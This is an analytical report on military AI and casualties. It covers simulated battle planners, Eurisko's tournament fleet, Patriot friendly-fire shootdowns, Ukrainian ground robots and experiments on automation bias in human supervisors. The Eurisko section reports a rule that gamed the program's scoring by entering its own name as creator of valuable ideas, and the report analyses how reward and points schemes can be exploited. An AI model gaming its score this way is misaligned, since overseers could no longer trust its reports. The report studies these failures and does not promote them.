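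Later events had a similar emphasis. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, covers a larger trial in May 2026. Its early findings were faster decisions and more options for commanders, but the analysis is still under way. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes work on operators' workload and getting Air Force and Space Force crews to use the same tools. The armed forces may be collecting casualty estimates that they don't publish. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, note that public evaluations of complete planning systems are scarce because of security rules and commercial secrecy.

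### An agent that can try to spare its own side

In a German project, researchers from Airbus and the German armed forces made losses part of an AI agent's goal. *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2023) describes how they trained the agent to command a battalion in a turn-based simulation. Each side had up to ten companies. The attacker had to take an area, and the defender had to hold it until the game ended.

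The agent received its priority as a short written instruction, which an operator could change during the battle. Each priority had its own reward. Early in training the agent had one fixed priority, and later the software picked several at random and weighted each in the reward. A full training run took a billion simulation steps and seven days on one server.

Möbius and colleagues then compared two instructions using the same trained agent. When told to attack as quickly as possible, the agent rushed forward while still trying to win. It moved its companies differently when told to keep its own losses as low as possible. The researchers remark that sparing its own forces was the better strategy in most cases.

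The paper illustrates the difference with maps of the companies' movements, and shows that one agent can learn to treat its own side's losses as more or less important when instructed. It does not report the number of losses under each instruction or the weights in the reward, so readers cannot tell how many losses the safer instruction avoided, how much extra time it took or how much ground it gave up.

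Möbius and colleagues also warn about rewards that are too simple. If units earn rewards for eliminating enemies but not for avoiding casualties or completing objectives, they may chase enemies at the expense of everything else. The warning is general and isn't based on a test of such an agent. COA-GPT's score only partly avoided this problem, since it deducted points for losses but left out the objective.

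The agent trained with several priorities learned more slowly at first than one with a single priority, but eventually won more often. The researchers think that changing goals led it to try a wider range of tactics. If that result holds in other simulations, designers might be able to add a priority for protecting their own troops without making the agent less effective.

### Eurisko's expendable fleet

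An older program, Eurisko, found a winning strategy that depended on heavy losses. In 1981 its creator Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, used it to design his fleet for a national tournament of the science-fiction war game Traveller. Each player had a budget of a trillion imaginary credits. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how the program fought some 10,000 simulated battles over several weeks, changing its designs after each one and recording the lessons as new rules of thumb. Lenat read the results each morning, encouraged promising ideas and removed mistakes.

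Most human players built about 20 agile ships with light armor and one enormous gun each. Eurisko built 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and fitted with many small weapons. In the first battle of the tournament, the enemy sank 50 of Eurisko's ships but lost 19 of its own 20, and Eurisko won. Most opponents surrendered within minutes, and one resigned without firing a shot.

Whether this counts as wasteful depends on the unit of measurement, as it did for RAND's bombers. Eurisko lost more than two and a half ships for every one it sank, but its losses were worth much less money. If both sides spent their whole budgets and the ships within each fleet cost about the same, Eurisko lost roughly 520 billion credits' worth of ships and the enemy lost 950 billion. Either side could have lost more crew members. Eurisko's search favored fleets that beat the previous fleet, so it didn't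 need to account for crew losses. A human checked the designs every day and accepted the heavy losses because they were part of how the fleet won.

The following year, the organizers changed the rules and Eurisko won again. Lenat told Gladwell (2009), in *How David Beats Goliath*, that the new rules rewarded a fleet's agility, and that Eurisko had any damaged ship sink itself, which raised the agility of the rest. In the same way, a military AI planner that earns points for a convoy's average speed can raise its score by abandoning a damaged truck and the people in it.

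The self-sinking story is less well supported than its popularity suggests. Johnson interviewed Lenat within a few years of the tournaments and reported the changed rules and the second victory, but not the self-sinking. That detail rests on Lenat's own memory after 27 years, which conflicts with Johnson's account on at least one other point. Johnson wrote that most ships in the 1981 fleet had heavy armor, while Lenat later recalled ships with no defense at all that sank when hit once. The self-sinking may well have happened, but the 50 lost ships are better evidence.

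Eurisko also produced a small, real example of the kind of shortcut Hamilton imagined. The program scored the worth of each of its ideas and recorded which rule had created it. Lenat noticed that one new rule's score kept rising even though the rule did nothing useful. It looked for the most valuable ideas and entered its own name as their creator. Nobody had designed the rule to cheat, but the scoring system rewarded rules for being credited with discoveries, and a rule could get that credit more easily by entering its name than by discovering something.

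### What the simulations leave out

Most of these simulated battles didn't represent people at all. COA-GPT's casualty figures count game units lost, regardless of how many soldiers each contains, and leave out anyone hurt in a unit that survives. A StarCraft unit that ends the battle with a tenth of its health isn't counted as a casualty, whereas a real platoon in that condition would have many dead and wounded.

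The enemy in the COA-GPT battle was also unusually easy to plan against. Its ground units took up fixed positions at three crossings and opened fire when someone came into range. Its one aviation unit flew a set route past them. The planning software had the position of every enemy unit when it wrote its orders. A real defender would hide some of its guns and move others towards the bridge where the attack was coming, so a plan that sends many units over one bridge could lose far more of them than the simulation predicts. Goecks and Waytowich acknowledge that the enemy was simplistic and want future versions to model a commander with intentions of its own.

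Vincenzo Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, sees a more fundamental problem. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), he argues that COA-GPT's measures assume every action has a clear and measurable effect, and leave out confusion, bad information and luck. They also count the loss of a leader the same as any other loss. He compares the count of enemy losses with the "body count" that American officials used to judge progress in Vietnam, and warns that it could discourage planners from choosing an encirclement that would avoid much of the fighting.

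Gallitelli notes that units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy deaths and played down their own to please their superiors. If a simulation's numbers came from such reports, software trained on it would underestimate its own side's losses in an attack.

Morale and surrender are harder to judge, because leaving them out can push the results either way. StarCraft units fight until the enemy destroys them, whereas soldiers often stop earlier. If both fleets in Eurisko's first battle had given up after losing 30 percent of their ships, and losses had mounted at a steady rate, the enemy would have quit after six losses, when Eurisko had lost about 16 ships instead of 50. Eurisko would still have won, and both sides would have lost far fewer crews. But if only Eurisko's crews had given up at 30 percent, perhaps because they realized that the plan was to let the enemy shoot at them, Eurisko would have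 lost, because its fleet would have quit after 29 losses with about nine enemy ships still fighting.

The second case matters more for planning software. A strategy that relies on people accepting heavy losses will look better in a simulation than in a war whenever those people can refuse, retreat or surrender. Simulated units can't do any of these things unless someone programs them to.

Designers could include leadership, morale and training in simulated battles, as some models of small-unit combat cited by Park and colleagues do, but the right values are hard to find. Gallitelli describes how Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel, tried to reduce such factors to a measure of combat effectiveness, and how South African mathematicians later found discrepancies in his formula. A military staff may still learn something without exact values. It could run the same plans against an enemy that moves,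 and again with units that stop fighting after losing a fifth, a third or half of their people, and then check whether the same plan still ranks first.

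## What deployed systems have done: friendly fire and robots in soldiers' place

Nobody dies in a simulation, so evidence about real deaths has to come from machines that armed forces have used in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen, and investigators have explained in some detail how it happened. Ukraine uses ground robots to take soldiers' places on dangerous trips. It has expanded their use very quickly, but its official figures don't show how many soldiers they have saved.

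### The British Tornado

The Patriot batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, while the U.S. Army (2004) claimed all nine as successes. None of those missiles killed anyone in the coalition, so the Patriot may well have saved more of its own side than it killed.

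At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado with a crew of two was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the summary of an official inquiry, the computer of a Patriot battery below identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of such missile worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The Patriot crew's radar screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

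The aircraft could still have identified itself. Identification friend or foe (IFF) lets a battery send out a signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. This battery sent an encrypted query, but the Tornado didn't answer. Ground crew had tested its IFF before the flight, yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely.

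The Patriot crew had few other ways to identify the contact. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. They had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms or threats specific to Iraq. They fired, and both airmen died instantly.

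If the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But if the contact had been a real missile, the crew could have been killed while they waited. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the existing rules. The British inquiry counted those rules among the causes, and also found that the people who planned the return routes had not taken account of the Patriot batteries' positions. The Tornado's crew couldn't use the procedure for aircraft with failed IFF because they didn't know theirs had failed.

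### The Navy F/A-18

Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, explains the second shootdown in *Patriot Wars*. The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it (a human "on the loop"). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

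Later in the campaign, electromagnetic interference created a false radar track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer controlling the batteries from battalion level, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached the place where the missile should have been, it switched on its seeker, found a Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

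The standby rule was supposed to put a human decision before every launch. It failed because the tactical director's order, meant as preparation, in effect gave permission to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand on the grounds that he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls the board's judgment hindsight bias and believes the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

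Hawley traces the problem to the automatic mode's logic, which engineers had adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower, where the sky is more crowded and contacts are easier to misidentify. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for operators to handle each step, and the Army came out of the war trusting the automation too much. Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper. A specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in 2003.

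Hawley may be harder on the Army than a neutral observer would be, because the events he describes proved him right. But the Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion. It described the Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, which it thought suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. In a briefing covered by Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines an earlier stage, how the military buys and develops its software, and uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of its four cases.

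In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he had mistaken for an enemy missile site. The Register (2004) quotes a CBS report, based on the experience of a journalist embedded with a battery, that the operators had been seeing false targets on their screens. Some did not exist, and others were friendly aircraft that the system had labelled as ballistic missiles.

### Why the right weights would not have been enough

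In the F/A-18 shootdown, the system was firing at a missile that did not exist, and nothing in its data linked the shot to a friendly aircraft. How much weight it gave to a friendly pilot's life therefore made no difference.

The Tornado raises a different problem, which comes from the number of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine missile engagements in 30 days. It gave the ratio of friendly to enemy as 4,000 to 1, though its counts work out to nearer 4,600 to 1. Suppose a detector catches every missile and mislabels only one friendly aircraft in 10,000. At the board's ratio, 4,000 friendly aircraft fly past for each missile, and the detector labels an average of 0.4 of them hostile. If the battery fires at everything labeled hostile and never misses, 0.4 of every 1.4 engagements, or about 29 percent, hit its own side.

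| Friendly aircraft mislabelled | Friendly aircraft hit per real missile | Share of engagements that hit a friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 29% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.4% |

Hawley counted 11 engagements in the actual war, two of which (18 percent) hit friendly aircraft. Those two errors amount to about one for every 20,000 flights, though two events are too few for a reliable rate. The F/A-18 shootdown also began with a false track rather than a mislabelled aircraft. The error rate per observation must have been far lower, because the Board estimated that the 60 or so Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft.

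Suppose the commander values every life on his own side equally, each missile that gets through would kill ten soldiers, and each aircraft carries two people. Under the rule that a weapon should fire when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*), the threshold is 2/(10 + 2), or 17 percent. With the one-in-10,000 detector, 71 percent of contacts labeled hostile really are hostile, so the battery should fire. For every five missiles it stops, it will also shoot down two friendly aircraft, saving 50 soldiers and killing four airmen. The formula gives the airmen's lives full weight, but no better policy is available with that detector.

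The commander could protect the aircrew by giving them extra weight. Once each airman counts for more than 12.5 soldiers, the threshold for firing rises above 71 percent. But then the battery never fires, because no contact is that likely to be a missile, and every missile kills ten soldiers. With this detector, changing the weights only moves the danger from one group of friendly troops to another. A more accurate detector could make both groups safer.

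A second, independent check that misidentified one friendly aircraft in 100 would cut the combined error rate from one in 10,000 to one in a million, and only 0.4 percent of engagements would hit a friendly aircraft. IFF was supposed to provide such a check. But the Patriot's criteria counted a missing reply as evidence of a missile, and a friendly aircraft whose power supply has failed doesn't reply either. The Defense Science Board found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had secured the money and support to fix it.

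### What changed after 2003

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers specifically authorized it. Hawley says this effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile lands. Friendly aircraft were much safer from the Patriot, but troops on the ground had less protection from missiles. No more missiles came, so no one died because of the restriction. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

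The Defense Science Board called for working IFF, better sharing of information between air defence systems, safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training. In Britain, the senior RAF officer who reviewed the inquiry wanted every aircraft to pass an IFF check after take-off and the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of IFF failure. The check might have caught the fault in time, since there is no sign that the Tornado's IFF worked at any point in its mission. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

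Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the Patriot can be wrong. It increased oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question how the system had classified a contact. But it did not lengthen training much, and under its personnel rules it still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when events did not go as planned. Hawley also blames the way the Pentagon buys weapons, which leaves most serious testing until a design is nearly finished, when engineers can change very little.

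The US Navy has had similar problems more recently. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that Navy investigators blamed the shootdown of one of the Navy's own jets on a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

On 2 March 2026, two days after the United States began its campaign against Iran, three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which were facing Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) reports that the shots came from a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. One of the American pilots had returned to action within about a month, when an Iranian missile hit his jet, according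 to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026).

The fullest explanation comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), a Romanian summary of their account, reports that Kuwaiti forces were on maximum alert and declared the F-15Es hostile when the jets appeared on radar. A single pilot then fired three missiles, and all three hit.

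None of these accounts attributes the mistake to automation. Software may have helped sort the radar contacts, but that is a guess. The incident makes it harder to blame the 2003 shootdowns on automation alone, since a human pilot brought down more friendly aircraft in one morning than the Patriots did in the whole invasion. The incident alone doesn't show whether people or machines make such errors more often, because that comparison also requires knowing how many friendly aircraft each correctly left alone.

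More cases may emerge. In *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), the Congressional Research Service lists 81 US aircraft lost or damaged, up from 42 in the May edition, and warns that the count may change because of classified information and uncertain attribution. A missile meant to protect civilians or nearby troops can also harm civilians. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) judge that a Patriot interceptor, probably US-operated, caused most of the damage to a group of homes in Bahrain on 9 March.

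### Ukraine's ground robots

In Ukraine, pilots steer small explosive drones by video to attack almost anything that moves near the front. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports that these drones have effectively stopped ordinary vehicles from delivering supplies, rotating troops and collecting the wounded there. Ukraine now sends uncrewed ground vehicles instead, mostly on simple supply runs. They also evacuate casualties, scout, lay and clear mines, launch drones and attack Russian positions.

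The Defence Ministry's monthly totals for ground robot missions have risen steeply. *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026), a report by the news site Censor.NET, gives 7,511 missions in January 2026, 14,059 in May and 19,969 in July. The total for October was 31,398. Much of the early growth came from more units using the robots. The number of units with them rose from 117 to 230 by early June, according to *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026). If those unit counts correspond to the January and May mission totals, the average unit ran about 64 missions in January and 61 in May.

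Robots have taken part in assaults too. In July 2025, Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers* (2025) reported that Ukrainian forces had for the first time captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. President Zelensky later claimed that such machines had taken a Russian position on their own, according to Antena 3's *Armata de roboți a Ucrainei începe să prindă contur* (2026). Infantry making the same attacks might have lost soldiers, but neither report estimates how many.

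People still drive most of these machines by remote control, though that is starting to change. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) describes a robot that travelled nearly 20 kilometers along a set route without an operator's intervention. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser to build a 3D model, and the robot used cameras and other sensors to avoid obstacles.

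### How many soldiers have the robots saved?

Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, regards every mission a robot carries out instead of a soldier as a potentially saved life, according to *Defense Forces carried out more than 16,600 missions in one month* (2026). The qualifier is needed because most supply runs would not have killed anyone even if soldiers had made them.

A rough estimate of the lives saved is the number of missions, times the share that soldiers would otherwise have carried out, times the chance of a death on each trip. Suppose half of October's missions replaced a human trip, and one in 200 of those trips would have killed somebody. The robots would then have saved about 78 lives that month. If only a tenth of the missions replaced a human trip, and the risk was one in 1,000, they would have saved about three. These shares and risks are invented, but the ministry's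 totals are equally consistent with both sets.

The totals don't show a loss rate either, because units log only successful missions. A month with 30,000 successful missions would look the same whether Russian forces destroyed 1,000 robots or 20,000. By late August, the ministry had signed contracts for more than 22,000 robots in 2026, almost twice as many as in all of 2025. It may be replacing heavy losses, equipping new units or both.

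The mission count is probably fairly reliable. Units record each mission in Delta, the military's battlefield information system, and UA.News' *For the first time, the Defense Forces' ground units carried out more* reports that specialists from Brave1, the state-backed platform for military technology, verified October's missions. This check is meaningful but not independent, and it establishes only that the missions took place.

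Soldiers from the regiment that ran the 20-kilometer mission said robots carry out no more than 0.3 percent of all medical evacuations. This figure doesn't come from an independent study, but people who work with the robots have little reason to understate their use. The robots could still be important if crews save them for wounded soldiers whom no medic can reach.

LondonLovesBusiness' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026) reports that robots from Artan, a special operations unit in Ukraine's military intelligence service, rescued 45 troops, moved more than 41 tonnes of supplies and covered 4,258 kilometers during the summer. These figures come from the intelligence service itself. The unit did not disclose how many robots took part or how many trips they made. Without a count of failed rescues, it is also hard to predict what results another unit could expect.

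### The points scheme

Ukraine rewards units for using robots. Each successful mission earns "e-points", which a unit can exchange for drones, ground robots, jammers and components through Brave1's online market. By late August, units had ordered almost 1.9 billion hryvnias' worth of ground robots this way. The scheme works like an objective function for the units, in which the points for each kind of mission set its value relative to the others.

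The scheme rewards saving soldiers only indirectly. A unit earns points when a robot completes a supply run or an evacuation, whether or not a soldier would otherwise have been in danger. Awarding points for evacuating a wounded soldier comes closest to rewarding a saved life. For supply runs, the scheme relies on the assumption that more robot missions mean fewer human ones.

That assumption can fail when routes differ in danger. Suppose a unit has one robot and two routes to supply, and each successful run earns ten points. On the quiet route, the robot gets through 95 percent of the time, and a soldier making the trip would have a one in 1,000 chance of dying. On the dangerous route, the robot gets through half the time, and a soldier's chance of dying would be one in 20. If soldiers have to make any delivery that the robot doesn't, the choice looks like this:

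| Where the robot goes | Expected points | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet route | 9.5 | 0.00095 |
| Dangerous route | 5 | 0.025 |

Sending the robot down the dangerous route prevents about 26 times as many deaths but earns only about half the points. A successful run there would have to earn more than 19 points for that choice to score higher. Awarding points per run, regardless of load, would also encourage units to split one delivery into two.

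A commander who knows the soldiers on the dangerous route might well send the robot there anyway. Planning software that assigned robots to maximize points would not, so the same scheme could do more harm if a military built it into the software.

One advantage of the scheme is that it rewards busy commanders for using a robot when sending a truck might be easier. Fedorov also argues that the verified results help the ministry see what works and expand it faster. But units can exchange points for more robots, so those that already complete many missions can complete still more. This is efficient if those units are skilled or face the worst danger, but if they simply have easier routes, the robots will go to the soldiers who need them least.

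### Where the danger goes instead

Ground robots still leave some people in danger. Oleksandr Yabchanka, a Ukrainian captain whose unit uses several types, said in 2025 that each one needs a crew, and that "we haven't reduced personnel, we've reduced risk." Someone also has to load the robot, and someone at the front has to unload it. Russian forces have reason to hunt the crews, since killing a trained crew could stop more missions than destroying one robot. A crew's death would not lower the count of missions it had already completed.

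Longer-range communications let a crew work further from the front, but they can fail. The soldiers who tested the self-driving robot hoped it would keep going if its satellite link dropped, and that its operators could pay more attention to mines and drone ambushes. If a supply robot stops in the open, the unit loses some ammunition or food, but if the robot is carrying a wounded soldier, he may lie within sight of Russian drones, and other soldiers may risk their lives to reach him.

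Letting the robot drive itself would help in both cases, but it would be much riskier to let an armed robot choose its own targets after losing contact. Like the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, the robot would be cut off from most outside information and would rely on its own sensors to tell friends from enemies.

Even when robots make each trip safer, an army can assign the people they free to more dangerous work. Artan's commander, Colonel Viktor Torkotiuk, has said that better logistics "frees up capabilities and forces for active operations and offensive actions." Ukraine has a strong incentive to do this because it has been recruiting far fewer soldiers than Russia.

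Suppose 100 drivers each have a 1 percent chance of dying in a given month, so one death is expected. Robots then take over the work of 80 of them. If those 80 move to safe jobs, expected deaths fall to 0.2. If they join assault units where the monthly risk is 3 percent, expected deaths rise to 2.6. Sending them there could still be reasonable if the attacks achieve something worth the added losses or if the extra soldiers let exhausted infantry rest. But the commander would be choosing to accept more deaths, and the robots would have made that choice possible by working as designed.

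## How well people supervise military AI

Armed forces usually guard against a machine's errors by having a person approve or watch what it does. This protects soldiers only if the person notices the errors. Supervisors can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Before 2003, the US Army had trained its Patriot crews to do something close to this. Supervisors can also fail through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

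Supervisors can get their own side's troops killed by trusting software too much or too little. If the software labels a friendly jet hostile, a supervisor who trusts it too much will allow the missile launch, while one who trusts it too little may fire even when it correctly labels the jet friendly.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to such advice. They recruited about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants judged from pictures whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten real rounds. They had ten seconds for each answer, or seven in the harder rounds, and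 some features were partly or completely hidden.

In most rounds, a "team member" then offered advice, and the person could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. This made eight combinations, plus a ninth condition with no advice.

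People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. How readily they followed the AI depended on their background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn split this background into familiarity (how much people had heard or read about AI), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (programming and using AI applications). The table gives the estimated chance that a person changed an answer after AI advice.

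| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn see a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. On this view, people with no background distrust AI, people with a little think they understand it, and people with a lot know when to check it. The results fit this pattern, though the differences are modest and the right-hand column is based on few people. Only 25 of the 9,000 got both quiz questions right.

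But changing an answer isn't necessarily an error. During practice, the average person got 2.65 out of five aircraft right, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to stick with their first answer. Among people who did badly in practice and had little background in AI, about half of the changes made after AI advice were corrections, no better than chance. Among those who did badly but had the most background in AI, nearly 70 percent were corrections. Knowing about AI seems to have helped people who were bad at the task tell good advice from bad.

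### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They measured errors in the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. These rounds include ones in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex.

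Even the 8.3 percent figure understates how often cadets missed the AI's errors, because a cadet who had already made the same mistake as the AI had nothing to change. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right. If they did equally well in the real rounds, 23 percent of the AI's wrong labels would have matched their own mistakes. Together with the 8 percent who were right and then switched to the AI's answer, this means cadets would have missed nearly a third of the AI's errors. The same calculation for the civilians gives about two thirds.

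Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. These figures are probably far too high. The paper says it looked for rounds in which the AI contradicted the person, but its totals suggest otherwise. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds and got AI advice in about 44 percent of their rounds, so they got advice in roughly 519 easier rounds. That is close to the paper's total of 516, which therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI's answer matched the cadet's. A cadet who was right, saw the AI give the same answer and moved on would then count as having rejected good advice. The civilian numbers fit the same explanation.

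The cadets' lower rate of following bad advice is better supported, but it's hard to say what caused it. West Point teaches cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this may have helped, though they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets were volunteers, 45 percent of those invited, and knew they might one day use such systems in combat. The civilians came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier.

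The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is honest, but in the experiment it was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. Responding to such labels could be a weakness, because officers then depend on whoever writes them, and a supplier has an interest in making its product sound well tested.

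### How a real watch differs

Both experiments put people under time pressure, and seven seconds is far less than the minute the Patriot crew had before it shot down the Tornado. But a wrong answer in the experiments killed nobody, and the participants hadn't been awake for two days or feared that the contact on the screen was coming to attack them. Fear could make a supervisor more likely to follow the machine's advice or, as on the Vincennes, less likely.

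The advice was also wrong about half the time, and an air defence system that unreliable would not be fielded. The high error rate probably made the supervisors look better than they would be at work. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Someone who has watched software get a thousand contacts right has little reason to study the next one closely, so improving the software can weaken the human check on the errors that remain.

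In the easier rounds people could also see the aircraft for themselves, while a Patriot crew sees mainly the results of its system's analysis. Without a separate source of information, a supervisor can doubt the machine but has little basis for correcting it.

Workload also affects how well people supervise military AI. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Pentagon's Maven targeting software, performed about as well as a cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war. If the output was comparable, each person had about a hundred times as many decisions to check.

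The aircraft task is the least relevant to planning software. It measured whether people act on bad advice, but not errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Such errors are the more likely danger when a program ranks plans without counting deaths, since nothing on the screen prompts the staff to ask about them. Whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile also has a definite answer, while whether a plan is worth nine deaths may not. A better test would give staff officers a set of plans in which the software's top-ranked plan wastes lives, then compare how many officers reject it when the screen shows expected casualties and when it doesn't.

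### What officers say they would trust

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about their trust in AI (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Nearly a hundred officers each rated nine imaginary AI systems. He randomly varied the systems' features, including accuracy, the degree of human control, civilian deaths, soldiers saved and contribution to the mission. He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

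Officers' trust averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control between human and machine, against 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Officers trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so trust did not always rise with human control. Trust averaged 0.70 for the most accurate systems and 0.59 for the least accurate.

The prospect of saving soldiers raised officers' trust in a system, but they typically trusted it only if it saved more than about 200 soldiers and contributed a lot to the mission. Civilian deaths had a stronger effect. Trust averaged 0.47 for systems that killed the most civilians and 0.58 for those that saved the fewest soldiers. Once civilian deaths passed about 20, trust fell however much the system helped the mission.

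One officer wrote that he or she would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many US soldiers. That one-for-one rate is specific enough for a programmer to use. Other officers might well reject it, and a survey that asked each officer for a rate would be more useful to designers than one that asks about trust.

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a separate experiment at the same colleges, which compared officers' trust in AI with their support for adopting it. Lushenko varied whether the AI worked on battlefield tactics or overall strategy and whether a human or a machine provided the oversight. A baseline group was told neither. For strategy, trust was 18.8 percent below the baseline under machine oversight and 10.5 percent below it under human oversight. But support was about 6.5 percent above the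 baseline for machine oversight of tactics, which Lushenko describes as machines controlling humans in combat. The officers supported this arrangement more than they trusted it, and he suggests that they may feel obliged to accept it.

An officer who distrusts a system might check it more carefully, or might approve its output anyway because everyone expects him to use it. A survey can't show which he would do. Lushenko notes that his survey didn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. His sample also doesn't represent the US military as a whole.

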